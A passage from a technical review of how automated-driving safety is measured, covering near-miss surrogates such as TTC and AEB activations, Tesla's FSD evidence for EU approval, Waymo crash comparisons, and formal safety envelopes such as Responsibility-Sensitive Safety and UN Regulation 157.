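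Johnsson also found that the number of critical events, by either measure, was closely related to the number of times road users met. Some relation is inevitable, since two people can't nearly collide without meeting, but a useful surrogate has to add information beyond that count. Johnsson thought the most likely explanation for the close relation was that the computer had wrongly classed many harmless meetings as dangerous. The result is consistent with the British Columbia finding. Part of the apparent predictive power of near-miss counts may come from exposure, which a city can measure far more cheaply.

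Researchers can also test whether a measure picks out dangerous moments in individual drives. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) compared six measures for rear-end conflicts, including TTC, DRAC and a probabilistic "risk field" that allows for uncertainty about what the other driver will do. The comparison used 85 events from the American 100-Car Study, which recorded volunteers' everyday driving. A clustering algorithm sorted the events by how hard and how suddenly the driver braked, and put 28 in a high-risk group.

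The researchers then set each measure's threshold so that it caught all 28, which made the comparison fair. For TTC, this could mean a threshold slightly above 4 seconds, compared with the usual 1.5 to 3. They scored the measures on accuracy, how early they detected the risk, robustness to uncertain conditions and computing time. None did well on all four. TTC was the quickest to compute but did poorly on early detection and robustness, while the risk field was the most robust but the slowest to compute.

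This comparison provides limited evidence about crashes, because only one of the 85 events was a crash and the "high-risk" label depended on the driver's braking. Lu and colleagues also left out events in which the driver steered or had no clear reaction. Those exclusions made the braking curves comparable, but they removed drivers who never react, who are the most likely to crash.

Newer measures learn from data what counts as dangerous. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ordinary driving, without examples of crashes, to learn how much space people normally keep in a given situation. The risk score rises as the actual space becomes unusually small, and extreme value theory converts it into a probability. On crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a much larger successor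 to the 100-Car Study, it outperformed existing measures and gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds. This is stronger evidence than the HERMES result in the last section, because analysts identified the SHRP 2 events from recordings rather than deriving them from other surrogate measures.

However, the network's baseline for normal spacing is the spacing that human drivers keep. All of these studies used human drivers or simulations of them, so even if a measure passed every test, its p would be known only for human drivers.

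### When the treatment is a new driver

Medicine has a well-developed theory of this problem. Doctors often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because waiting for strokes or deaths takes too long. In the 1980s, they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats died more often. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Irregular beats predicted death in untreated patients, but suppressing them with those drugs increased deaths.

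Prentice gave the formal condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate is valid for a treatment if, once you know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. A correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough, because a treatment can change one without changing the other.

In automated driving, the treatment is a change of driver. Prentice's condition then requires that an encounter with a TTC of 1.2 seconds be equally likely to end in a crash whether a person or a computer is driving. In terms of p:

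crash ratio = conflict ratio × (p for software / p for people)

If software has half as many conflicts as human drivers but each conflict is twice as likely to end in a crash, it crashes as often as they do.

There are good reasons to expect p to change, some upward and some downward. Software that reacts in a fraction of a second can avoid a crash at a TTC too short for most people, so its conflicts may overstate its danger. But software that fails to recognise an overturned lorry will drive into it without braking, with no earlier near misses to warn of the crash. Software can also change the surrogate directly, as the heart drugs did. If a developer limits acceleration to 2.9 m/s², the vehicle will never record an event above 3 m/s², however badly it judges gaps.

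Medical statisticians usually want several trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. The equivalent here would be several fleets, or several versions of one fleet's software, each with a conflict rate and a crash rate. Few such pairs of rates are public, but Tesla published a set in 2026.

### Tesla's evidence for Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains responsible. To sell FSD across the European Union, Tesla needs exemptions from driver-assistance rules, and to get them it has to show that FSD is at least as safe as those rules require. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence named after the relevant provision, compares Teslas driving with FSD to Teslas driven by hand. Both groups have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB).

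The main surrogate is the rate of AEB activations. On North American highways in 2025, AEB activated 30.9 times per million miles with FSD and 118.6 times in manual driving. Tesla argues that each activation reflects a real risk of a crash, so fewer activations mean fewer near misses.

The same dashboard gives North American rates for "major collisions", meaning those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. Readers can therefore check the surrogate against the outcome. The last two columns below come from dividing Tesla's collision counts by its AEB counts.

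| Road type (North America, 2025) | AEB rate, FSD ÷ manual | Major-collision rate, FSD ÷ manual | Major collisions per 10,000 AEB activations, manual | The same, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.27 | 0.55 | 18 | 38 |
| Arterial | 0.20 | 0.31 | 26 | 42 |
| Urban collector | 0.19 | 0.50 | 33 | 87 |
| Local access | 0.16 | 0.60 | 29 | 107 |

FSD has fewer AEB activations and fewer major collisions on every type of road, so the AEB rate correctly shows the direction of the difference. But it exaggerates the size of the difference everywhere, most of all on local roads, where the AEB rate is 84 percent lower with FSD and the major-collision rate is only 40 percent lower. A regulator who saw only the AEB figures and assumed that p was the same for both kinds of driving would have expected about a quarter of the collisions that FSD actually had on local roads. Chance is not a plausible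 explanation for this gap, because the 95 percent interval for the local collision ratio runs from 0.45 to 0.79, far above the AEB ratio of 0.16.

This doesn't prove that near misses under FSD are more dangerous. A car hit from behind at a red light is in a collision without activating its own AEB, and if such collisions are equally common in both modes, they move the collision ratio closer to 1. Tesla also counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. If it did not apply the same rule to AEB, some activations that followed a driver's takeover would count as manual. Whatever the cause, collisions per AEB activation differ between the two modes by a factor of 1.6 to 3.7, so the AEB rate fails Prentice's condition as a measure of how much safer FSD is.

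### The European figures

Tesla had driven too few miles with FSD in Europe to make a useful comparison of collision rates. Its engineering fleet had covered about a million miles there, without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Manually driven Teslas in Europe average about 1.2 collisions over that distance, counting both major and minor ones, so a fleet with the same collision rate would have roughly a 30 percent chance of having none. Tesla therefore relied on surrogate measures.

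On European highways, AEB activated at 7.6 times per million miles with FSD and 112.6 in manual driving. On arterial roads the figures were 6.7 and 303.8. These are huge differences, although the FSD figures come from four activations and one. On urban collectors, with 27 activations, the rate was 70 percent lower with FSD. (The dashboard's text gives a range of 77 to 97 percent for all roads except local ones, which its own table contradicts.)

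Local roads are the exception, with 682.7 AEB activations per million miles with FSD and 653.6 in manual driving. The FSD rate is based on 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, and its 95 percent interval runs from 481 to 941. Tesla attributes this imprecision to the short distance, the small count and a mix of software versions. The interval is probably still too narrow, because it treats the activations as independent, but Tesla's own test showed that they came in clusters.

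So the result can't show whether FSD is better or worse than a person on European local roads. It also shows how poorly a surrogate measure can transfer between regions. Manual drivers had about twice as many activations per mile on local roads in Europe as in North America, while FSD had 12 times as many.

Tesla states that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are associations, not causal estimates. It separates the figures by road type, which matters because FSD covers a larger share of its miles on highways. But within each road type, owners still choose when to switch the system on. If they take over in heavy rain or near a school at closing time, those difficult miles count as manual driving.

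The European comparison is also unbalanced because Tesla's own trained operators drove the FSD cars, while ordinary owners drove the others. Tesla argues that this makes the data more informative about the software, because it had trained the operators to intervene as little as possible. An operator who holds back may let AEB activate where an owner would have braked, but one who knows the system's weak points can also step in earlier than an owner would. The bias could go either way, and nobody can estimate its size without data from ordinary European drivers.

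### What an AEB activation means

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates when a collision is imminent and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. Suppose a van pulls out and a driver who was looking at the radio notices it late. AEB brakes, and the car records an activation. If driving software recognises the van equally late but brakes hard by itself, AEB may not activate. A count of activations would then include only the first encounter, even though both were equally close.

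Tesla's figures for hard braking allow a rough check of whether the software is merely braking hard before AEB can, since they include braking by the software, the driver or AEB. If it were, hard braking would fall much less than AEB activations. With FSD on North American highways, braking above 3 m/s² was 58 percent less frequent and AEB activations were 73 percent less frequent, so substitution may explain some of the fall in activations. On other roads, hard braking was 81 percent less frequent, about the same as the fall in AEB activations. Substitution therefore can't explain most of that fall, at least off the highway. The check is rough because 3 m/s² is firm braking, well short of an emergency stop.

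It also can't detect the opposite failure. If FSD and AEB depend on the same cameras and both miss the van, neither brakes, so the AEB and hard-braking counts stay low until the collision.

Two of Tesla's other surrogates, horn use and turn-signal use, are weaker. FSD cars used the horn far less and, in Europe, the turn signal more. But a person has to press the horn, and someone supervising has less reason to do so than someone driving. The software operates the turn signal itself, so a higher count shows that it signals, which is good practice but little evidence that it chose a safe gap.

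All the figures in the dashboard also describe the software and a human supervisor together. On fixed routes through six European cities, FSD passed 99.2 percent of 73,230 intersection tests, and Tesla recorded a failure whenever the safety driver had to intervene. Nobody knows what would have happened in the 572 failed tests without that driver, so none of these figures can support a claim about the software driving alone.

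### The dispute and the vote

The public argument began with different numbers, the American safety statistics that Tesla had shown to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands, as Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported in June 2026. According to Tesla's slides, FSD's crash rate per mile was less than a seventh of the average American driver's, and it could save 32,000 lives a year. Ten of the eleven independent researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing and not a safety analysis, according to New Mobility News' *Reuters: Tesla used misleading safety data to win FSD approval in Europe* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, describes one objection, that the estimate of lives saved assumed replacing every vehicle on American roads with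 an FSD-equipped Tesla at least seven times as safe.

The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, which had granted the first European approval in April, rejected the accusation within days, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). It said that Tesla had not supplied misleading data, that RDW had also done its own tests, and that about 40,000 cars with the system had covered some 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without significant incidents. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would be expected to have about four major collisions over that distance. A clean record would therefore be modest evidence in FSD's favour, if "significant incident" covers every major collision and the system was active for most of the distance.

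In October, a Reuters investigation, carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), reported criticism of the surrogates themselves from seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the studies Tesla had sent to regulators. They considered horn and turn-signal use poor indicators of crash danger. They considered hard braking a better one, but said its relation to crash rates is not well established. They also questioned the comparison between trained operators and ordinary owners, and found no evidence in the European study that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

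RDW did not comment to Reuters on Tesla's European data, though it defended its assessment as objective and independent. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says RDW checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, had its own data experts review the statistics, and tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. These serious checks answer any suspicion that Tesla miscounted, but they don't establish whether a correct count of AEB activations predicts crashes when software is driving. The road tests couldn't establish this either, because 3,000 hours at 50 km/h is about 93,000 miles, and manually driven Teslas in Europe go some 3.5 million miles between major collisions. A test of that length can find bad behaviour, such as running a red light, but is too short to measure a crash rate.

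The researchers are right to doubt the surrogates, and the North American figures support them more strongly than their general objections do. But those figures also show fewer major collisions with FSD on every type of road. FSD with an attentive driver is therefore probably safer than manual driving in the conditions where owners use it, though by much less than the AEB rates suggest. Tesla's European surrogates add little evidence for this.

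In September, Tesla published more direct European evidence, collision counts from customers' cars in the five countries that then allowed FSD, based on more than 100 million kilometres of driving between April and August. Reuters gives the counts as 12 collisions with FSD and 627 in manual driving, and Tesla put the FSD collision rate at 4.1 times lower than the manual rate. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone means the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8. The comparison is still affected by who switches the system on and when, but it needs no assumption about p and uses data from ordinary drivers.

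Member states have not yet voted on EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Germany's transport minister backed a fast decision in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). By late November, Italy's endorsement had brought the number of supporting states to 12 of 27, three short of the number required (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). A vote could take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation (*Q&A*, 2026, which uses the system's new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving). The European Commission wants further safety changes before it grants approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

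### Crash rates as a check

Driverless fleets now allow a stricter comparison, because no supervisor is there to prevent the software's mistakes. Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes relies on a correction for crashes that human drivers never report, so evidence from a different kind of record is useful.

Insurance claims offer a comparison that does not depend on Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, because the people who file claims have no reason to report a human driver less often than a robotaxi. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 78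 and 26. Claims are still a biased measure, since they mostly cover crashes for which the insured vehicle was at least partly to blame. A robotaxi that brakes unpredictably and gets hit from behind may cause a crash without incurring a claim.

Crash records also show that changing the driver reduces some kinds of crash more than others. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for each crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent than the human benchmark, and injury crashes involving cyclists were 82 percent less frequent. A conflict count that combines the two types would need a different p for each.

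An operator with this much data can calculate p for its own software by dividing its crashes of each type by its conflicts of that type. It can then apply that value to the next software release, which will have plenty of conflicts long before it has enough crashes. This assumes that the update leaves p roughly unchanged, which is a safer assumption than that p is the same for human drivers and software, but the operator still needs to check it as crashes accumulate. Tesla's figures suggest calculating p separately for each type of road, because with FSD, a thousand AEB activations correspond to about four major collisions on a highway and eleven on a local road.

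## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and other formal safety envelopes

Estimating p, the share of conflicts that end in a crash, takes years of records, and a software change can make the estimate wrong. A safety envelope avoids the need for this estimate. It is a rule that classifies states as safe or unsafe and prescribes a response when the vehicle leaves the safe ones. Its designers try to prove that a vehicle obeying the rule will not cause a crash.

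The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that society would accept automated vehicles only at about one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and a developer would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The researchers also distrusted counts of takeovers by safety drivers, because the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases.

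RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The rules are an interpretation of the legal duty of care, and RSS uses mathematics to turn them into distances and required actions.

### How far behind is safe

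Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind takes a moment to respond before braking too. A gap is safe in RSS if the cars don't touch even when the follower happens to be accelerating during that moment. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the follower's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The follower guarantees to brake at b_min or harder, and assumes that the leader will brake no harder than b_max.

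Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s²:

- v_r ρ is the distance the follower covers while responding, if it keeps its speed: 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres.
- ½ a ρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates: 0.25 metres.
- (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) is its braking distance from the 31 m/s it has then reached: 961 / 8 = 120.1 metres.
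- v_f² / (2 b_max) is the leader's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the leader also moves forward before it stops: 900 / 16 = 56.3 metres.

The safe gap is 79 metres. If the follower guarantees 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 80.1 metres and the safe gap to 39. (TTC is infinite at either distance.) Changing the other values moves the answer too:

| Values, both cars at 30 m/s | Safe gap |
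|---|---|
| As above, follower guarantees 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| Follower guarantees 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| Follower guarantees 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| Follower guarantees 4 m/s² but responds in 0.3 s | 70 m |
| Follower guarantees 4 m/s², leader may brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Follower guarantees 4 m/s², leader may stop instantly | 135 m |

The row with the 0.3-second response uses example values from Hasuo (2022), *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model's logic. Hasuo describes b_min as the hardest comfortable braking. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake harder than 6 m/s², so a developer could defend either 4 or 6. In choosing a value, the developer commits to the software braking that hard and the brakes being able to deliver it.

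If a developer assumes a car can brake at 6 m/s² and has it follow at 39 metres, but its worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car will hit the stopped leader at about 18 m/s (64 km/h) in the worst case. Assuming 4 m/s² from the start would require a 79-metre gap, which would cut the capacity of a motorway lane of 4.5-metre cars at 30 m/s from about 2,500 cars an hour to about 1,300. The proof holds for both braking values, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Most of the judgment about safety lies in that choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this and argued that regulators should set the parameters.

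### Side by side

For cars in neighbouring lanes, RSS imagines that each one accelerates sideways towards the other for the response time and then brakes its sideways motion to nothing. A car already moving towards the other at sideways speed u would cover

s(u) = uρ + ½ a_lat ρ² + (u + a_lat ρ)² / (2 b_lat)

and the safe lateral distance is s(u₁) + s(u₂) + μ, where μ is a small allowance for the wobble of ordinary lane-keeping.

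In the earlier example of two-dimensional TTC, one car drifted at 1 m/s towards another whose side was 1.7 metres away. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and an allowance of 0.1 metres, the safe distance is 1.4 metres. The gap is therefore safe when the drift begins, but falls below the safe distance about 0.3 seconds later.

A situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. Cars travelling side by side never have a safe longitudinal distance, and cars in the same lane never have a safe lateral one, but neither pair is in danger as long as its other distance is safe.

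The required action, called the proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last. For the drifting car it was the lateral distance, so the car has to stop moving sideways but needn't brake. For a car that gets too close to the one ahead, it is the longitudinal distance. During the response time, this car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off again until the gap is safe. The car ahead only has to avoid braking harder than b_max. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the one on the wrong side to brake harder.

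If the other driver fails to respond properly, a car must also try to avoid the collision, as long as it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else.

### Why no collision follows

The proof is an induction over time. For a car following another, it runs like this:

1. Before the follower first sets off, the gap is safe and nothing has collided.
2. While the gap stays safe there can be no collision, because the cars would have to pass through an unsafe gap before touching.
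3. Suppose that the gap becomes unsafe. Just before, it was long enough for the worst case: the leader brakes at b_max, and the follower accelerates for the response time and then brakes at b_min. The proper response is never worse than this, so the cars can't touch before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped.
4. If the gap is safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the follower has stopped, it waits for a safe gap and then the argument returns to step 2.

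A vehicle can run this check against every other road user separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Under the theorem, a car that responds properly will not run into a car ahead that brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. If every road user complies, there are no collisions. An RSS vehicle can still be in a crash, however. On a busy motorway, a car with others in front, behind and on both sides has no escape if they close in, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. Hasuo compares the rules to a contract that each driver may rely on the others to keep. After a crash, whoever broke the contract is liable. If someone rams a robotaxi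 at a red light, the crash therefore adds to the robotaxi's crash rate, although it did nothing wrong under RSS.

### What formal verification found

A written proof can contain a gap that readers miss, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, rebuilt the longitudinal rules in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling moving objects. KeYmaera X verified the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for oncoming cars. The same-direction proof relies on showing that the follower can always stop short of the place where the leader could stop. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the minimum following distance cannot be reduced, because if the follower starts any closer, some behaviour that the rules allow ends in a collision.

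They left the lateral rules for later. The longitudinal argument doesn't apply to them, because a car has to stop before it can go from forward to reverse but can change from drifting left to drifting right without a pause. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extended mathematical proofs to intersections, again assuming that the vehicles involved follow their rules.

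These proofs assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, meaning that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the hardest braking assumed for the leader. A developer might reasonably enter other values. Suppose a car at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and is following a lorry at 25 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the car needs 75 metres to stop and the lorry 78, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But a car that close would hit the lorry, because it stays faster than the lorry for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 11 metres in that time.

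Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found and repaired this gap. Their version also calculates the separation when the two speeds are equal, and uses the longer required distance. The original theorem was correct because its proof excluded such brakes, but the formula alone does not show when that condition is violated.

The verbal rules were harder to formalize. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of them into deontic logic, which deals with what an agent ought to do. To the rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken", they had to add that somebody must be given it, because otherwise every car at a junction could wait for ever. Under one early translation, a car sliding on a wet road and unable to stop had a duty to make everyone else give way, which it has no means of doing. They solved this by stating the duty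 more passively, so that a car does not proceed if it hasn't been granted the right of way.

They considered the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding a crash without causing another to be too vague to translate. Mobileye's definition of a legal evasive manoeuvre makes part of the last rule precise, but it assumes that the other car will keep behaving as it does now. TTC is unreliable because it depends on the same kind of forecast.

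### Ice, slopes and unseen cars

Koopman and colleagues also raised the most practical objection, which is that braking depends on tyres, brake temperature, the road surface and its slope, and whether the car is using some of its grip to turn. (Their criticism was not hostile, since Intel, Mobileye's owner, paid for the research and employed one of them, Weast.) A slippery road that halved both cars' braking would lengthen the safe gap in the standard example from 79 metres to 143. The two cars can also have different grip on the same road. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² on a cleared strip while the follower's wheels are on snow that allows only 3 m/s², the safe gap is 119 metres.

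They calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under various braking limits. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, when a car with excellent brakes follows one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, when a car on ice follows one with excellent grip. No fixed distance suits both cases. If a developer always assumes ice, nobody will want to use the car, but if the developer always assumes a dry road, the guarantee won't hold in winter.

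One proposal divides the vehicle's operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own limits and its own safety proof. Its proponents acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but it is confined to whether the vehicle has correctly identified which region it is in, which engineers can test. The vehicle can also switch to the limits for icy roads early, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

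*VLM-CASE* (2026) goes further by using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to adapt the envelope to the surroundings. Any such method makes the guarantee depend on an estimate. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) identifies underestimating the grip of the vehicle in front as the dangerous error. If the software estimates that this vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s² when it can brake at 8, it calculates a gap of 60 metres instead of 79.

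If the software hasn't detected the car ahead, it has no gap to check, so no choice of parameters helps. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this point about the rule against hitting someone from behind, and real crashes have involved such failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem. They propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object, so that developers can check each system against recorded data, on the order of 100,000 hours.

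The reply depends heavily on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. But if one in a thousand of one system's failures coincided with a failure of the other, because of glare or an unusual vehicle shape, the joint rate would be about 30 times higher. 100,000 hours of recordings would contain only about three failures of each system, far too few to show how often they coincide.

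### Cautious cars in dense traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a car that kept these distances to still make progress in traffic. They explicitly rejected the idea that a careful driver never affects anyone else, because a car changing lanes would then have to wait for a gap so large that nobody behind needed to adjust. They also expected software to respond faster and brake more effectively than people, which shortens the required distance.

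Even so, *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, treats the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with a version that assumes instant reactions and the hardest possible braking. These assumptions suit a test designer looking for situations that are only just survivable, but would be reckless to use in a car.

Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) at the chip company NVIDIA made a more specific complaint in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*. They argued that any rule that calculates safe lengthways and sideways distances separately, and requires a car to keep at least one of them, forbids a manoeuvre drivers use to change lanes in a traffic jam. The driver edges in diagonally until someone yields, and partway through, the car is too close to the one behind it both lengthways and sideways. The researchers were promoting a rival product,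 but the geometry is right. How much this restriction matters depends on the parameters, since the required distances are short at walking pace.

Limited visibility poses the same dilemma, because a child could be standing behind any parked car. Koopman and colleagues point out that if drivers assumed a child was behind every parked car, cities would be in permanent gridlock. They suggest setting the level of caution by context, so that a ball rolling into the street would make the car slow almost to a stop. This is sensible, but it brings back the probabilities that the formal method was supposed to avoid.

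### Blame in place of harm

The last objection is that RSS determines responsibility, which is the wrong thing to assess. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian standing at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, even though its light is green, but it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop.

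Most courts would probably agree. But a company whose cars pass thousands of such crossings a day may prevent some of those deaths by slowing its cars slightly, and RSS gives it no reason to. The distance formula also omits mass and injury, so a motorcycle and a lorry with the same speed and assumed braking get the same gap.

RSS can also overlook harm to third parties, because a vehicle checks only its own relation to each other road user. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly for no good reason, so that the car behind does the same and a third car runs into it. They derive from their logic that RSS permits a car to facilitate such a crash. This matters less in practice than the derivation might suggest, because it concerns a crash that the car could have prevented and brings about deliberately, and few developers would program a car to do that. Still,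 a vehicle can comply with every pairwise rule and cause collisions between the vehicles behind it.

Defenders of RSS can fairly reply that a driver who guarded against everything others might do could never move, and that the law has always limited what drivers must guard against. RSS makes that limit explicit, so anyone can inspect it and investigators can use it to decide who was at fault. But a regulator who wants fewer deaths also needs crash rates.

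### Other envelopes and the UN driver models

Hasuo singled out the work towards IEEE 2846 among the standardisation efforts that draw on RSS. The standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. Whoever applies the standard chooses the values, so it doesn't settle the choice between 79 metres and 39.

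NVIDIA's Safety Force Field also relies on worst-case braking. It gives every road user a safety procedure, normally to brake at a certain rate and steady the steering. A road user's claimed set is the stretch of road it could occupy at each future moment if it brakes at that rate or harder, up to its maximum. Road users must start their procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. Because a claimed set doesn't grow once the procedure has begun, separate sets stay separate and the vehicles inside them can't collide.

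For one car following another, this is close to the RSS formula without the response time. In the standard example, if the brakes acted at once, the claimed sets would meet at a gap of about 56 metres with braking of 4 m/s² and about 19 metres with braking of 6 m/s². Nistér and colleagues leave each vehicle to add a margin for its own delay. The method treats both directions of movement together, so it can allow the diagonal merge. But it depends on perception, as RSS does, since NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* describes a calculation from perceived obstacles.

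United Nations Regulation 157, which dates from 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without a driver's supervision. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation decides what is preventable by simulating a skilled and attentive driver. It also contains a direct rule for cut-ins, quoted in a presentation for SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving. Once the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, the system must avoid a collision if

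TTC > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

This is the time to collision that leaves just enough distance to react in 0.35 seconds and then remove the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 1.18 seconds. The rule doesn't account for braking by the car that cuts in.

One of the regulation's simulated drivers, the careful and competent human driver, also relies on TTC and responds when it falls below 2 seconds. Another, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its settings, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s² and an assumed 7 m/s² for the other car's braking. For two cars at 30 m/s, a stopping calculation with those values gives a gap of about 71 metres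 for comfortable braking and 33 metres for maximum braking. The model uses the range between such distances to decide how hard to brake, so its designers didn't have to choose a single gap.

In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared these approaches in simulation. Their scenarios, taken from drone recordings of German motorways, were 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases of the car ahead braking. They ran each scenario ten times, with starting headways from 2 seconds down to 0.2, and counted collisions.

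| Model | When it brakes | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Leader brakes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 cut-in rule | TTC below a limit that depends on speed | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | TTC below 2 s | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | Both safe distances violated | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Either of two danger measures above zero | 387 | 23 | 15 |

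When the leader braked, the model based on the cut-in rule crashed in 46 percent of runs and RSS in 0.1 percent. The two models that wait for a low TTC start too late, as in the tailgating example, because they ignore the leader's deceleration. (The cut-in rule was not written for a braking leader, so this is a harsh test of it.)

RSS still had 293 collisions. These don't contradict the theorem, because many runs started with a gap that was already unsafe, and in some cut-ins the other car drove into the side of the simulated one. De Gelder and Op den Camp counted collisions, low TTCs and hard-to-avoid situations, but not unnecessary braking, so a model that often braked without need would have scored well.

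Their main concern was that the regulation describes a braking lead vehicle only by a starting speed, a final speed and an average deceleration. For most combinations of model and criterion, runs built from that description missed many of the failures that occurred when the same model faced the vehicle's recorded movement. All four models are meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver, but their collision counts on the same traffic differed by a factor of up to 367. Whether a collision counts as preventable can therefore depend on which model the assessor picks.

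### From an envelope to a score

Researchers often use the safe distance that an envelope defines and discard the rest. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses that distance to label scenarios safe or dangerous. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) reduces the Fuzzy Safety Model to a true-or-false check, which removes the graded braking that distinguishes it. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) use the RSS distance to detect danger in driving logs. They say they leave out the notion of responsibility, which is reasonable for that purpose.

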